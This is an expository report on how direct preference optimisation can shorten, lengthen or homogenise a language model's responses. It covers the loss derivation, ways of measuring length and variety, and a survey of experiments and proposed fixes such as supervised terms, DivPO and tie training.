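# Short responses and narrow style after direct preference optimisation, and the objectives meant to prevent them

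## How direct preference optimisation trains a model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged better. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). DPO removes the need for RLHF's second model, which scores responses, and for its training loop, in which the language model keeps generating new text to be scored. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course on RLHF, lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, all from the second half of 2025, among the models trained with DPO.

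DPO can also make the length and style of a model's answers worse. The explanation depends on how a model assigns probability to a whole response and what makes a response stop.

### Tokens and the end of a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out:

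π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response of T tokens, and π is the model, often called the policy in the literature. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, called the response's summed log-probability. This sum depends heavily on the response's length. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the summed log-probability is about −6.9 for a response of 10 tokens and about −69 for one of 100 tokens. The mean log-probability, the sum divided by the number of tokens, is about −0.69 for both.

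A language model stops generating when it produces the end-of-sequence token, which is part of its vocabulary. The length of an ordinary model's response depends on the probability of this token at each position, not on a separate length setting. If the probability were 1% everywhere, responses would average 100 tokens; at 2% they would average 50. In practice the probability is tiny in the middle of a sentence and much higher where an answer could plausibly finish, so a modest change at a few such places can alter the length considerably. If the model doesn't produce the token, the response ends when it reaches the user's limit on the number of tokens, even if that is mid-sentence.

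### Example responses and preference pairs

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer requests. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example from early work with GPT. When prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to raise the probability of each response, token by token, with the same objective as in pretraining. The responses normally include the end-of-sequence token, so SFT also trains the model on where answers end.

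SFT requires someone to supply a good response, while preference data requires only a judgement between two. A preference pair is a prompt with one response marked chosen and one marked rejected. Jurafsky and Martin adapt two pairs from a public dataset of dialogues with an assistant. In the first, the prompt asks what malaria is. The chosen response quotes a short definition from a health agency, and the rejected one only says that it doesn't know. In the second, about garlic as a cold remedy, the chosen response says briefly that it may help but will make you smell, and the rejected one is longer and more enthusiastic. The chosen response is therefore the longer one in the first pair and the shorter one in the second. The label records only which response was chosen, so it is impossible to tell from a single pair whether the preference was for accuracy, length or tone.

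To learn from such labels one needs a model of how preferences arise. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a numerical score, the reward r, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its probability is 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, its probability is 0.95. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

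### From a reward to a loss

In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model to the preference pairs and then train the language model to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over responses that the model itself writes. The second term is a penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, here how far the model has moved from the reference model π_ref. The reference is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model, and β is the price of moving away from it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was fitted to, and without some restraint the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Protection against narrow output was therefore part of the objective from the start.

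DPO begins with this same objective and solves it on paper.

1. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's own responses. Maximising the objective is therefore the same as minimising the average of log(π / (π_ref · e^(r/β))). The denominator does not add up to 1 over all responses, so one divides it by its total, Z(x). What is left to minimise is the KL divergence between π and the rescaled denominator, plus a constant. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, which gives the optimum:

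   π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

2. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and nobody can compute it. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the optimal model instead:

   r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

3. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses and cancels. The part that survives, β times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, is the implicit reward.

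4. Put the model in training, π_θ, in place of π*, and choose its parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the loss is

   L = −log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log(π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − log(π_θ(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x))

Δ is the margin without β, and βΔ is the margin between the two implicit rewards.

In the formula in step 1, the optimal model's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled. Suppose one response has a reward 0.2 higher than another. Its odds against the other grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, when β = 0.1, but only by about 1.5 when β = 0.5. A larger β therefore keeps the optimal model closer to the reference model, though a later section covers how this works in real training runs. Every response that the reference model could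 produce keeps a nonzero probability, so in theory the optimal model retains some of the reference model's variety at any β.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the change of variables can express any reward as an implicit reward, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt, as long as the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability.

That equivalence holds at the exact optimum, but a training run has a finite set of pairs. In RLHF, the penalty applies to text the model writes during training, so it would rise as the model drifted towards one-line answers. DPO generates no text during training, and its loss uses the reference model's probabilities only for the two responses in each pair. The probability of every other response, including a very short one absent from the data, changes only as a side effect. Lambert lists the fixed dataset's coverage as one of the method's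 limits.

### What one update does

Training lowers the loss by small steps against its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For one pair the gradient is

∇L = −β · σ(−βΔ) · (∇log π_θ(y_c | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_r | x))

The bracket pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The loss depends only on the difference between their implicit rewards, so it can improve even while the chosen response loses probability, a problem covered in a later section. The factor σ(−βΔ) is a weight between 0 and 1. It is large when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward, and it shrinks as the chosen response's lead grows.

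Suppose that, part-way through training with β = 0.1, a pair's chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and its rejected response has a log-ratio of −3. The chosen response is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected response about a twentieth as probable. This gives Δ = 2 − (−3) = 5 and βΔ = 0.5, so the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474 and the gradient weight is σ(−0.5) = 0.378. At the start of training, the model and the reference are normally identical, so Δ is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The pair in this example therefore still has about three-quarters of its initial weight, even though the two probabilities have moved a long way apart.

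| Δ | βΔ, with β = 0.1 | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The weight never reaches zero. There is no margin at which the loss is satisfied and the push ends, only a gradual fading.

Rafailov and colleagues think the weighting matters a good deal. They compared DPO with unlikelihood training, a cruder method that raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's without the weighting. On a summarisation task, unlikelihood training produced text that repeated the word "when" for many lines. They attribute this to lowering probabilities without constraint. The failure is related to those covered in this report, although the output was far too long.

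Each log-ratio is a sum over the tokens of a response. A log-ratio of +2 on a 100-token response is an average of 0.02 per token, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The same average on a 400-token response gives +8. Long responses can therefore shift the margin through very small changes to each token, while the end-of-sequence token contributes only one term. Liu and colleagues list length bias among the properties that later variants of DPO try to correct, and Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a widely used implementation, includes an option that divides the sum by the number of tokens. Whether the imbalance favours longer or shorter answers depends on the pairs.

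### The vocabulary of a training run

Training computes the loss on one batch of pairs at a time and updates the model's parameters after each batch. Each update is called a step, and the learning rate sets its size. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during the run. Developers can compare checkpoints and keep the best one.

By default, Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs, β = 0.1 and a learning rate that rose gradually to 0.000001 over the first 150 steps. One of their datasets, Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, holds about 170,000 pairs, so an epoch using all of them would take roughly 2,700 steps. No SFT model existed for that dataset, so they fine-tuned a general language model on the chosen responses alone and used it as the reference.

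The learning rate and the number of steps largely determine the training budget, the total amount of updating. The direct preference optimisation paper appeared in May 2023, but by Lambert's account people did not find data and settings that worked until about the autumn. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert singles out "surprisingly low learning rates" as what they had to discover.

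### Two ways the result can go wrong

Length collapse is a fall in response length far below what the prompts call for, as when someone asks for an essay and receives a sentence. The end-of-sequence token has become too probable too early in the response. A short answer to a question that needs no more is not length collapse.

Style narrowing is a loss of variety in form, wording or approach. It can appear across prompts, as when every answer opens with the same phrase followed by a bulleted list, or across repeated answers to one prompt, as when ten attempts at a story are nearly identical. Style narrowing and short responses can occur separately. A model may write long answers that all follow one template, or short answers that still differ from one another.

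DPO does not always shorten responses. Rafailov and colleagues print one exchange in which a user asks for help with an essay on the civil rights movement. The response people preferred in the dataset is three sentences long and consists mostly of questions about what the user wants to write. The DPO model's response was many times longer, with a long paragraph of history and a string of follow-up questions, and was cut off at the length limit. This is a single sample, printed as a case where GPT-4 judged the DPO response more helpful.

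## How to recognise collapse in length and style

People who complain that preference training has made a model terse or formulaic may be describing length collapse, style narrowing, or shorter sentences in responses that are as long as before. Each needs its own measurement, because a metric that detects one can miss the others completely.

A test for collapse compares the model before preference training, normally the reference model, with the model after it. Both should answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings, because a change in settings could be mistaken for an effect of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested a pretrained model with its recommended settings and with those of their own experiment, which had a lower temperature, meaning that sampling favoured the most probable tokens more strongly.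 The model's answers varied 11% less in meaning with the experiment's settings.

### Measuring length

The basic measure of response length is the median number of tokens, words or characters, reported with a measure of spread such as the 10th and 90th percentiles. The mean alone can hide a collapse. For example, a model might write about 145 tokens for every prompt before training. After training, it might write 50 tokens for 90% of prompts and, for the other 10%, never produce the end-of-sequence token and run on to a cap of 1,000. The mean is still 145, but the median has fallen to 50 and the share of outputs at the cap has risen from zero to 10%. The true lengths of responses that reach the cap are unknown, so if there are many of them, it is worth raising the cap and running the test again.

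When a prompt states a length, one can divide the output's length by the requested length. For other prompts, it helps to group them in advance by whether they call for a phrase, a paragraph or an essay, and to compare output lengths within each group. Two-word answers, which appear in the knowledge experiments of the next section, may be fine for a quiz question but useless for an essay prompt. If outputs get shorter only on prompts that call for a phrase, the model may just have stopped padding.

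Sentence length needs to be measured separately from response length, because a 300-word answer can go from 15 sentences of 20 words to 30 sentences of 10 words without changing its total length. A model ends sentences with full stops and responses with the end-of-sequence token, and how soon it produces each can change independently. None of the experiments described below includes sentence length among its main results, so they provide no evidence that DPO shortens sentences.

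### Measuring repetition and variety

Counting how often a sequence of several words recurs in a response measures repetition within it. Repetition across responses shows in the share that open with the same few words, contain a bulleted list or use a particular turn of phrase. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) counted such features in Chinese texts. A construction meaning "not only … but even more" occurred 3.24 times per 1,000 words in 24 texts by language models, and 0.12 times per 1,000 words in 86 university-entrance essays by students.

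To measure variety across repeated answers, one needs several samples for each prompt. Karouzos and colleagues draw 16. An embedding model turns each sample into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Semantic variety is then

D = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of samples

Sixteen samples form 120 pairs. A D near 0 means the samples have nearly the same content, and a D near 1 means they have little in common. The Vendi score expresses the same similarities as an effective number of different answers, from 1 when all 16 samples are identical to 16 when they are completely dissimilar.

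Counts of distinct words and phrases can rise even as a model's responses become more alike in meaning. On a set of story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that semantic variety fell from 0.54 in a pretrained model to 0.20 in its fully trained version, while a score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Embeddings can miss repetition too, because they mostly reflect subject matter. Ten stories with different plots and the same structure might still score as varied, which is a reason to keep counting openings, lists and stock phrases.

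These measures show a change in variety but not how much variety there should be. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use human answers as the standard. They estimate the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match, then divide the model's probability by the human one. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as the human population, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than people. Before training, three of their four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on survey questions. On programming problems, where they used similarity instead of exact matches, the range before training was 0.74 to 1.64. They trained the models with SFT, so their results don't apply directly to DPO, but the ratio would work equally well for it.

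Another test is to ask the model to write differently, which helps show whether it has lost the ability or only has a narrow default. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used SFT, RLHF and DPO to train models to favour one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. With each method, the favoured side came to dominate the answers to neutral prompts, and with more training the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. Prose style may behave differently from values, but it can be tested the same way, by asking for an essay without bullet points, or for at least 800 words, and checking whether the model complies.

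### An essay writer that shrank to 75 characters

Qian, an independent researcher, wanted to remove the stock phrases and tidy parallel sentences that Chinese readers recognise as machine-written. After three attempts based on speech and prosody failed, Qian tried DPO. The model was a small version of Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters and some extra pretraining on text. It wrote eight short essays for each of 32 prompts, which asked for about 300 characters.

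A second language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, then compared each pair of essays twice, with the order reversed the second time. Qian kept only the pairs on which the two judgements agreed, which were 307 of 382, then used 240 for training and held out the other 67. The two essays in a pair never differed in length by more than 100 characters.

The first run, on 89 pairs, reduced the median output length from 237 characters to 151, although the other results were good. In 24 blind comparisons on held-out prompts, the judge preferred the trained model 18 times and the original twice, with four ties, which is a win rate of 0.833 if a tie counts as half. The rate of repeated text fell from 0.114 to zero. When Qian trained on all 240 pairs for more steps, the median length fell to 75 characters, a quarter of what the prompts asked for. A length check set before the experiment detected the problem before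 anyone evaluated the essays.

| Run | Training pairs | Loss | Steps | Median characters, results table | Median characters, running text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | – | 237 | – | – |
| 1 | 89 | DPO | 300 | 151 | – | Win rate 0.833 |
| 2 | 240 | DPO | 480 | 75 | 75 | Rejected: length collapse |
| 3 | 90, within 30 characters | DPO | 270 | 121 | 170 | Rejected: still short |
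| 4 | 240 | DPO + supervised term, weight 0.3 | – | 173 | 246 | Rejected: style gains lost |
| 5 | 240 | DPO + supervised term, weight 0.1 | – | 156 | 213 | Win rate 0.771 |

The paper's results table and main text differ substantially for runs 3, 4 and 5. This discussion uses the table's figures, which are better for comparing runs because they are direct measurements on the same 32 prompts under identical generation settings.

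Qian attributes the shortening to the judge's preference for shorter essays. The chosen essay was the shorter one in 68% of the pairs where the judge's verdicts were consistent, and DPO trained the model to write less. The two essays in a pair never differed by more than 100 characters, but the median length of the model's essays fell by 162 characters.

It is less clear why the second run was so much worse than the first. Each step used one pair, so the first run made about 3.4 passes through its data (300 steps on 89 pairs) and the second made 2 (480 steps on 240 pairs). The second run had more pairs and more updates but saw each pair less often, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes.

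Qian first tried to fix the data. Balancing lengths across the whole dataset did not help, because DPO learns from the difference within each pair. Run 3 therefore used only pairs whose essays were within 30 characters of each other, but the median length was still just 121. Qian's explanation is that the judge was rewarding colloquial Chinese, which tends to be brief, so preferring that style also favours shorter responses. The matched pairs may also have kept some direct preference for shorter text. Qian notes elsewhere in the paper that, among texts within 30 characters of each other, the judge still picked the shorter one 62% of the time.

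The second repair changed the loss, by adding a supervised term:

L = L_DPO − w · (1/|y_c|) · log π_θ(y_c | x)

Here |y_c| is the number of tokens in the chosen response and w is a weight. The term directly rewards a high mean log-probability for the chosen essays. Those essays were of roughly normal length, which is presumably why the term keeps the model from writing 75-character ones.

At a weight of 0.3, the median length recovered to 173, but the improvement in style disappeared. Qian scores how closely a text resembles spoken Chinese. The original model scored 2.06 and the first run scored 3.67, but the figure given for the run at weight 0.3 is −0.66. At a weight of 0.1, the score was 6.00 and the median length was 156.

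By these figures, the supervised term reversed only the worst of the collapse. Both repaired models wrote more than twice as much as the model from run 2, but still far less than the original 237. The preferred repair produced essays only five characters longer than those from the first DPO run, which had no supervised term. By the figures in the running text, 246 and 213, however, the repair was nearly complete.

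The win rates also need careful interpretation, because the same judge supplied the training labels and scored the results, and a judge that likes short essays will tend to reward a model for writing less. In the 16 comparisons where the two essays were within 100 characters of each other, the win rate was 0.765 for run 1 and 0.688 for run 5. Qian, the sole author, acknowledges that the study covers one genre, one small model, one language model as judge, two weights and eight held-out prompts, with no firm confirmation from human readers. The experiment is good evidence that DPO can produce length collapse, but it only weakly supports conclusions about how often this happens or which weight would prevent it elsewhere.

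### Two datasets on which answers doubled in length

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result in an earlier experiment, reported in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two public datasets of human preferences. These were the Anthropic dialogue collection that Rafailov and colleagues had also used, and TL;DR, which consists of Reddit posts with short summaries. They ran DPO on each dataset at three values of β (0.5, 0.1 and 0.05) and sampled 256 answers from each model.

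People favoured slightly longer responses in both datasets. In the dialogues, chosen responses averaged 79.6 in length and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. In the summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2, a difference of 8%. The DPO models produced answers about twice as long on average, and many had lengths far outside the range in the data. Smaller values of β gave longer answers.

In a run on the dialogues with β = 0.1, answers grew to almost twice the length of the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about that point. Over the rest of the two epochs, length and the KL divergence from the reference model kept rising, but the win rate did not improve. Checking length only at the end of training would not show when the growth happened.

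GPT-4 is known to favour long answers, and Park and colleagues suspect that this is why the win rate peaked so soon. Qian's judge favoured short ones. In both cases the evaluator probably shared the bias that was distorting the model's answers, so a rising win rate did not rule out a problem.

Park and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in the implicit reward. It had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the dataset, but length accounted for 30% to 46% of its variance on answers that the trained models wrote. They conclude that the model exploits errors in the implicit reward on text unlike its training data, much as models trained with RLHF exploit errors in a separate reward model.

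This is plausible, but part of the correlation may come from how the implicit reward is calculated. A model's own samples are, on average, more probable under that model than under the reference, and the implicit reward sums this difference over tokens, so longer samples tend to have higher rewards. Either way, the margin on the training pairs can look healthy while generated answers double in length, so the only way to detect the change is to generate text.

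Park and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment covered only one model size and two fairly small datasets. They also propose a length penalty, described in the section on SimPO and other length corrections. Qian's review of the literature calls DPO's length bias well studied and cites two further papers. The LD-DPO paper traces the bias to how the loss adds up token probabilities, and the Length-Controlled DPO paper shows that length biases in preference data carry over into the trained model. Both support the general finding, but as Qian describes them, neither repeats the doubling on the two datasets Park and colleagues used.

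In both experiments, the model's responses shifted in the direction its preference pairs favoured, and by much more than the chosen and rejected responses differed. The experiments used different languages, models, datasets and sources of preference, so the comparison alone cannot prove that the pairs determined the direction. It does show that DPO doesn't always shorten responses or always lengthen them.

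### The stage at which variety disappears

Length is a poor guide to variety. Karouzos and colleagues compared 15 tasks and found that answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, averaged 137 words, while answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, averaged 142. Yet semantic variety was 0.128 on GSM8K and 0.262 on TruthfulQA. These averages over 13 models compare different tasks, so they don't show how variety changes when one model's answers to one prompt get shorter.

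The main aim of the study was to find out which training stage removes the variety. The experiments used Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. Two branches of the family go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. The Think branch writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its SFT data came from only two teacher models. The Instruct branch answers directly and learned from a broader mix of sources. A third branch, RL-Zero, skips SFT and DPO. All measurements covered only the final answers, not the reasoning.

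| Branch | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | single stage | 93% |

The figures are percentages of the pretrained model's semantic variety, averaged over the 15 tasks. In the Think branch, nearly all the loss occurred at SFT, before DPO. The Instruct branch's SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62%. Training on the broader data restored some of that variety, and DPO then removed 23 points.

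Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference at DPO mainly to the state each model was in before that stage, since a model that already gives nearly identical answers has little variety left to lose. But the preference pairs also differed between the branches, and each branch was run only once, so the design cannot isolate the cause. It does show that the same method, applied within the same family of models, can remove a lot of variety or hardly any.

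The drops behind these averages also vary widely by task. In the Instruct branch, DPO caused a drop of 63 points on CRUXEval, a test of predicting what a program does, and 53 points on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The drop was 9 points on story writing and only 2 on WildBench, a collection of real user requests.

DPO raised variety in four cases. In the Think branch, variety rose by 1 point on MBPP, a set of programming tasks, and by 5 and 3 points on algebra and geometry problems from the MATH dataset. In the Instruct branch, it rose by 21 points on GSM8K, but reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37 points.

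A rise in variety may only mean that the model makes more varied mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among correct answers alone. On GSM8K, it rose from 0.098 to 0.137 in the Instruct branch, so that gain was real. In the Think branch, variety among correct answers hardly changed on the algebra problems (0.051 to 0.053) or the geometry problems (0.080 to 0.082), and most of the apparent gain on those problems came from wrong answers.

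The same reasoning applies to losses of variety. On HumanEval, another programming test, less than 10% of the fall in variety from the pretrained model remained when only correct programs were counted. The rest came from the disappearance of errors, which training is meant to remove. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about format, 83% of the fall remained. The news summaries have no single correct answer to filter by, but a judge model preferred the Instruct branch's summaries to the reference ones 20% of the time before DPO and 95% after. Few people would undo DPO to get the variety back. Stories are a harder case because a reader may well want sixteen different ones.

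### Variety in invented people and story ideas

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose tasks that call for varied outputs. One task asks a model to invent a person, giving a first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed data format. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, named more than a tenth of its people Astrid. To measure variety, the researchers drew 10,000 outputs from each model and divided the number of different names, cities or occupations by the number of outputs in the correct format.

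| Training | Average variety | Outputs in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 24.07% | 45.51% |
| SFT, fixed dataset | 17.43% | 99.58% |
| DPO, fixed dataset | 20.44% | 99.25% |
| SFT, new samples during training | 17.10% | 99.54% |
| DPO, new samples during training | 8.54% | 99.99% |

In each DPO pair, the chosen output had the correct format and the rejected one did not. The choice did not depend on names or cities. Ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset still appears to have lowered variety from 24% to 20%.

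That fall is doubtful because the two scores come from samples of different sizes. The original model got the format right less than half the time, so its score is based on about 4,550 outputs, compared with about 9,925 for the DPO model. Repeats accumulate as a sample grows, which lowers the percentage of distinct values even if the underlying variety stays the same. The DPO model produced more distinct values, roughly 2,030 per attribute against 1,100. A fair test would have compared equal numbers of valid outputs.

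The trained models all got the format right almost every time, so they can safely be compared with one another. On a fixed dataset, SFT left less variety than DPO. Online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new samples and training on them, had the most severe loss of variety. It produced only about 850 different values per attribute, fewer than the original model produced with half as many valid outputs. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that online training can reinforce a loss of variety, because a model with less varied output also supplies less varied training data. But online SFT has the same loop and scored about the same as SFT on a fixed dataset, so the loop cannot be the whole explanation. Repeated rounds of DPO, discussed in the section on β and the number of epochs, also train a model on its own recent output.

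In another task, each model listed five keywords for a story with a given title, and the original Llama model then wrote a paragraph from each list. Sets of 16 stories averaged 708 different words with keywords from the DPO model, 704 with keywords from an SFT model and 766 with keywords from the original model. The original model wrote all the stories, so the 8% fall from 766 to 708 reflects a narrower range of ideas. The task doesn't measure whether DPO also narrowed the prose.

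DivPO, the method the paper is named after, keeps DPO's loss but changes how pairs are chosen. It samples a pool of responses for each prompt. The chosen response is the rarest of those with a high enough quality score, and the rejected response is the most common of those that score badly. Training on a fixed dataset of these pairs raised variety in the invented people to about 45%, roughly double the original model's score, even though the trained model produced more valid outputs. For one story title, "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words in total, and 11 of the lists included "witness". The DivPO model's lists contained 58 different words, with the same average quality score.

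## Checking the preference pairs for length and style differences

The gradient of the DPO loss explains how a small but consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses can change a model's answers as much as it did in the essay and dialogue experiments. It also suggests what to check for in a dataset before training.

### How a shared difference adds up

Every pair has a weight of 1/2 at the start of training, so the first gradient, averaged over the dataset, is

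∇L = −(β/2) · average of (∇log π_θ(y_c | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_r | x))

Training moves against the gradient, so the first step shifts the model's parameters along the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. Any feature that is more common in the chosen responses, such as accuracy, brevity or bullet points, contributes to this average whether or not it makes a response better.

Content differences tend to be specific to a prompt. One pair may favour the right date for a battle and another a clearer recipe, and these preferences require largely unrelated parameter changes, whereas preferring the shorter response requires much the same change in every pair. Suppose each of 100 pairs contributes two parts to the parameter change, a content part of size 1 in an unrelated direction and a length part of size 1 in the same direction every time. When the contributions are averaged, the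 length part still has size 1, while the content parts combine to about 1/√100, or 0.1. If the shorter response wins in only 68% of pairs, as with the judge in Qian's essay experiment, the length part is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, still well above 0.1. The example is idealised because accuracy and helpfulness also recur across pairs, and without that DPO would be of little use.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether the preference pairs determine the direction in which a model's style changes. They used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that initially averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response. When the chosen responses had three headings and the rejected ones two, the trained model averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When they reversed the preference, it averaged 1.1, and with three headings on both sides it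 averaged 6.1. SFT on the three-heading responses lowered the average to 4.4 because the model imitated them, whereas DPO extrapolated along the difference between chosen and rejected responses, far past anything in the data. Real datasets are rarely so uniform, but the opposite result under the reversed preference is good evidence that the pairs caused the effect.

### Why zero average difference may not be enough

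The first step does not determine where training ends up. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) worked out the end point for a simplified model in which a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. Some features make a response better, while others are spurious, meaning they accompany the preferred responses in the training data without improving them.

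For each pair, let q be the chosen response's quality minus the rejected one's, and let s be the same difference in length. Let w_q and w_s be the weights that DPO adds to the reference model for quality and length. With E for the average over pairs, and as long as the margins stay small, the optimum satisfies

E[q²] · w_q + E[qs] · w_s = (2/β) · E[q]

E[qs] · w_q + E[s²] · w_s = (2/β) · E[s]

In the second equation, length can gain weight in two ways. One is through an average length gap, E[s], which also drives the first step. The other is through a nonzero E[qs], which means that the length gap varies with the quality gap from pair to pair. Moya and colleagues call this leakage, because weight meant for quality leaks into length.

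Balancing lengths over the whole dataset makes E[s] zero but can leave E[qs] nonzero. Suppose E[q²] and E[s²] are both 1 and E[qs] is 0.5, so that the chosen response tends to be longer in the pairs where it is much better. The second equation then gives w_s = −0.5 · w_q. The model acquires a preference for short responses half as strong as its preference for quality, although the chosen responses are no shorter on average. This happens because, when margins are small, the loss pulls every pair towards the same margin. Pairs with a large quality gap would overshoot it, and a penalty on length reduces the overshoot.

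The two effects can also cancel. If annotators respond only to quality, in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and longer responses win more often only because they tend to be better, the optimum puts no weight on length. A length gap is therefore a sign of possible bias, not proof of it, and discarding pairs until the gap disappears could introduce a bias. But real training runs usually stop well short of this optimum, so the average gap still matters.

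More data of the same kind does not help, because the averages stay the same. Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature, and labelling one response in each tie "chosen" at random. The ties favour neither side on average, and the loss on them is lowest when the model is indifferent between the two responses, so they pull the weight on the spurious feature towards zero. In the simplest case, where length varies as much in the ties as in the ordinary pairs and is unrelated to quality, the weight on length is multiplied by the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture. If 25% of the pairs are ties, it falls by a quarter, while the weight on quality stays the same.

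One test used a language model that chose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as lobby size, were associated with the better hotel in training but did not affect its value. Ordinary DPO scored 92% on new pairs of the same kind and 64% on pairs where those details were associated with the worse hotel. DPO with ties scored 92% and 87%.

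Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, asked which ties are worth adding. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally, so they ranked ties by the size of the margin that an ordinary DPO model gives them. With 500 ties chosen this way, a small Llama model scored 92.1% on the reversed hotel test, against 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a second task they inserted emojis into safe and unsafe responses. The safe responses usually had more emojis than the unsafe ones in training and fewer in the test. The model scored 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. Each tie paired a safe response with a copy of itself without the emojis. A tie for length could pair an answer with a padded version, but someone would have to check that the two are equally good.

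Ties cannot correct errors in the judgement that declares two responses equal, a point raised in a comment exchange under *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a post about the original paper. An earlier paper, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), found that adding ties to ordinary DPO reduced performance in translation and summarisation. Those ties came from existing quality judgements, not from a deliberate change of style, so the results don't strictly conflict. The hotel and emoji tests are encouraging, but they measured accuracy in choosing between responses with planted features, so they do not show that ties prevent length collapse in generated text.

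### Training against correct answers

A common way to build preference pairs is to use a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) show how this can go wrong in *Style-Debiased DPO*. They first continued pretraining Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about 265 articles so that it would store the articles' content, then used preference training to help it recall that content.

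The 52,582 preference pairs came from questions about the articles, half multiple-choice and half free-text. The chosen response was a prepared answer with brief reasoning, and the rejected one was the model's own answer. In the multiple-choice pairs, chosen responses averaged 61 words and rejected ones 135. In the free-text pairs, the averages were 73 and 254. The rejected response was longer in 98.1% of the multiple-choice pairs and 99.5% of the free-text pairs.

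A judge model with access to the article rated about two thirds of the rejected answers factually correct. For a question about how the last man on Earth reacts to the Chrysler Building in a ruined city, the chosen and rejected responses both give option C, in 76 and 116 words respectively. Training on such a pair lowers the probability of a correct answer, and the model can learn only from the difference in form.

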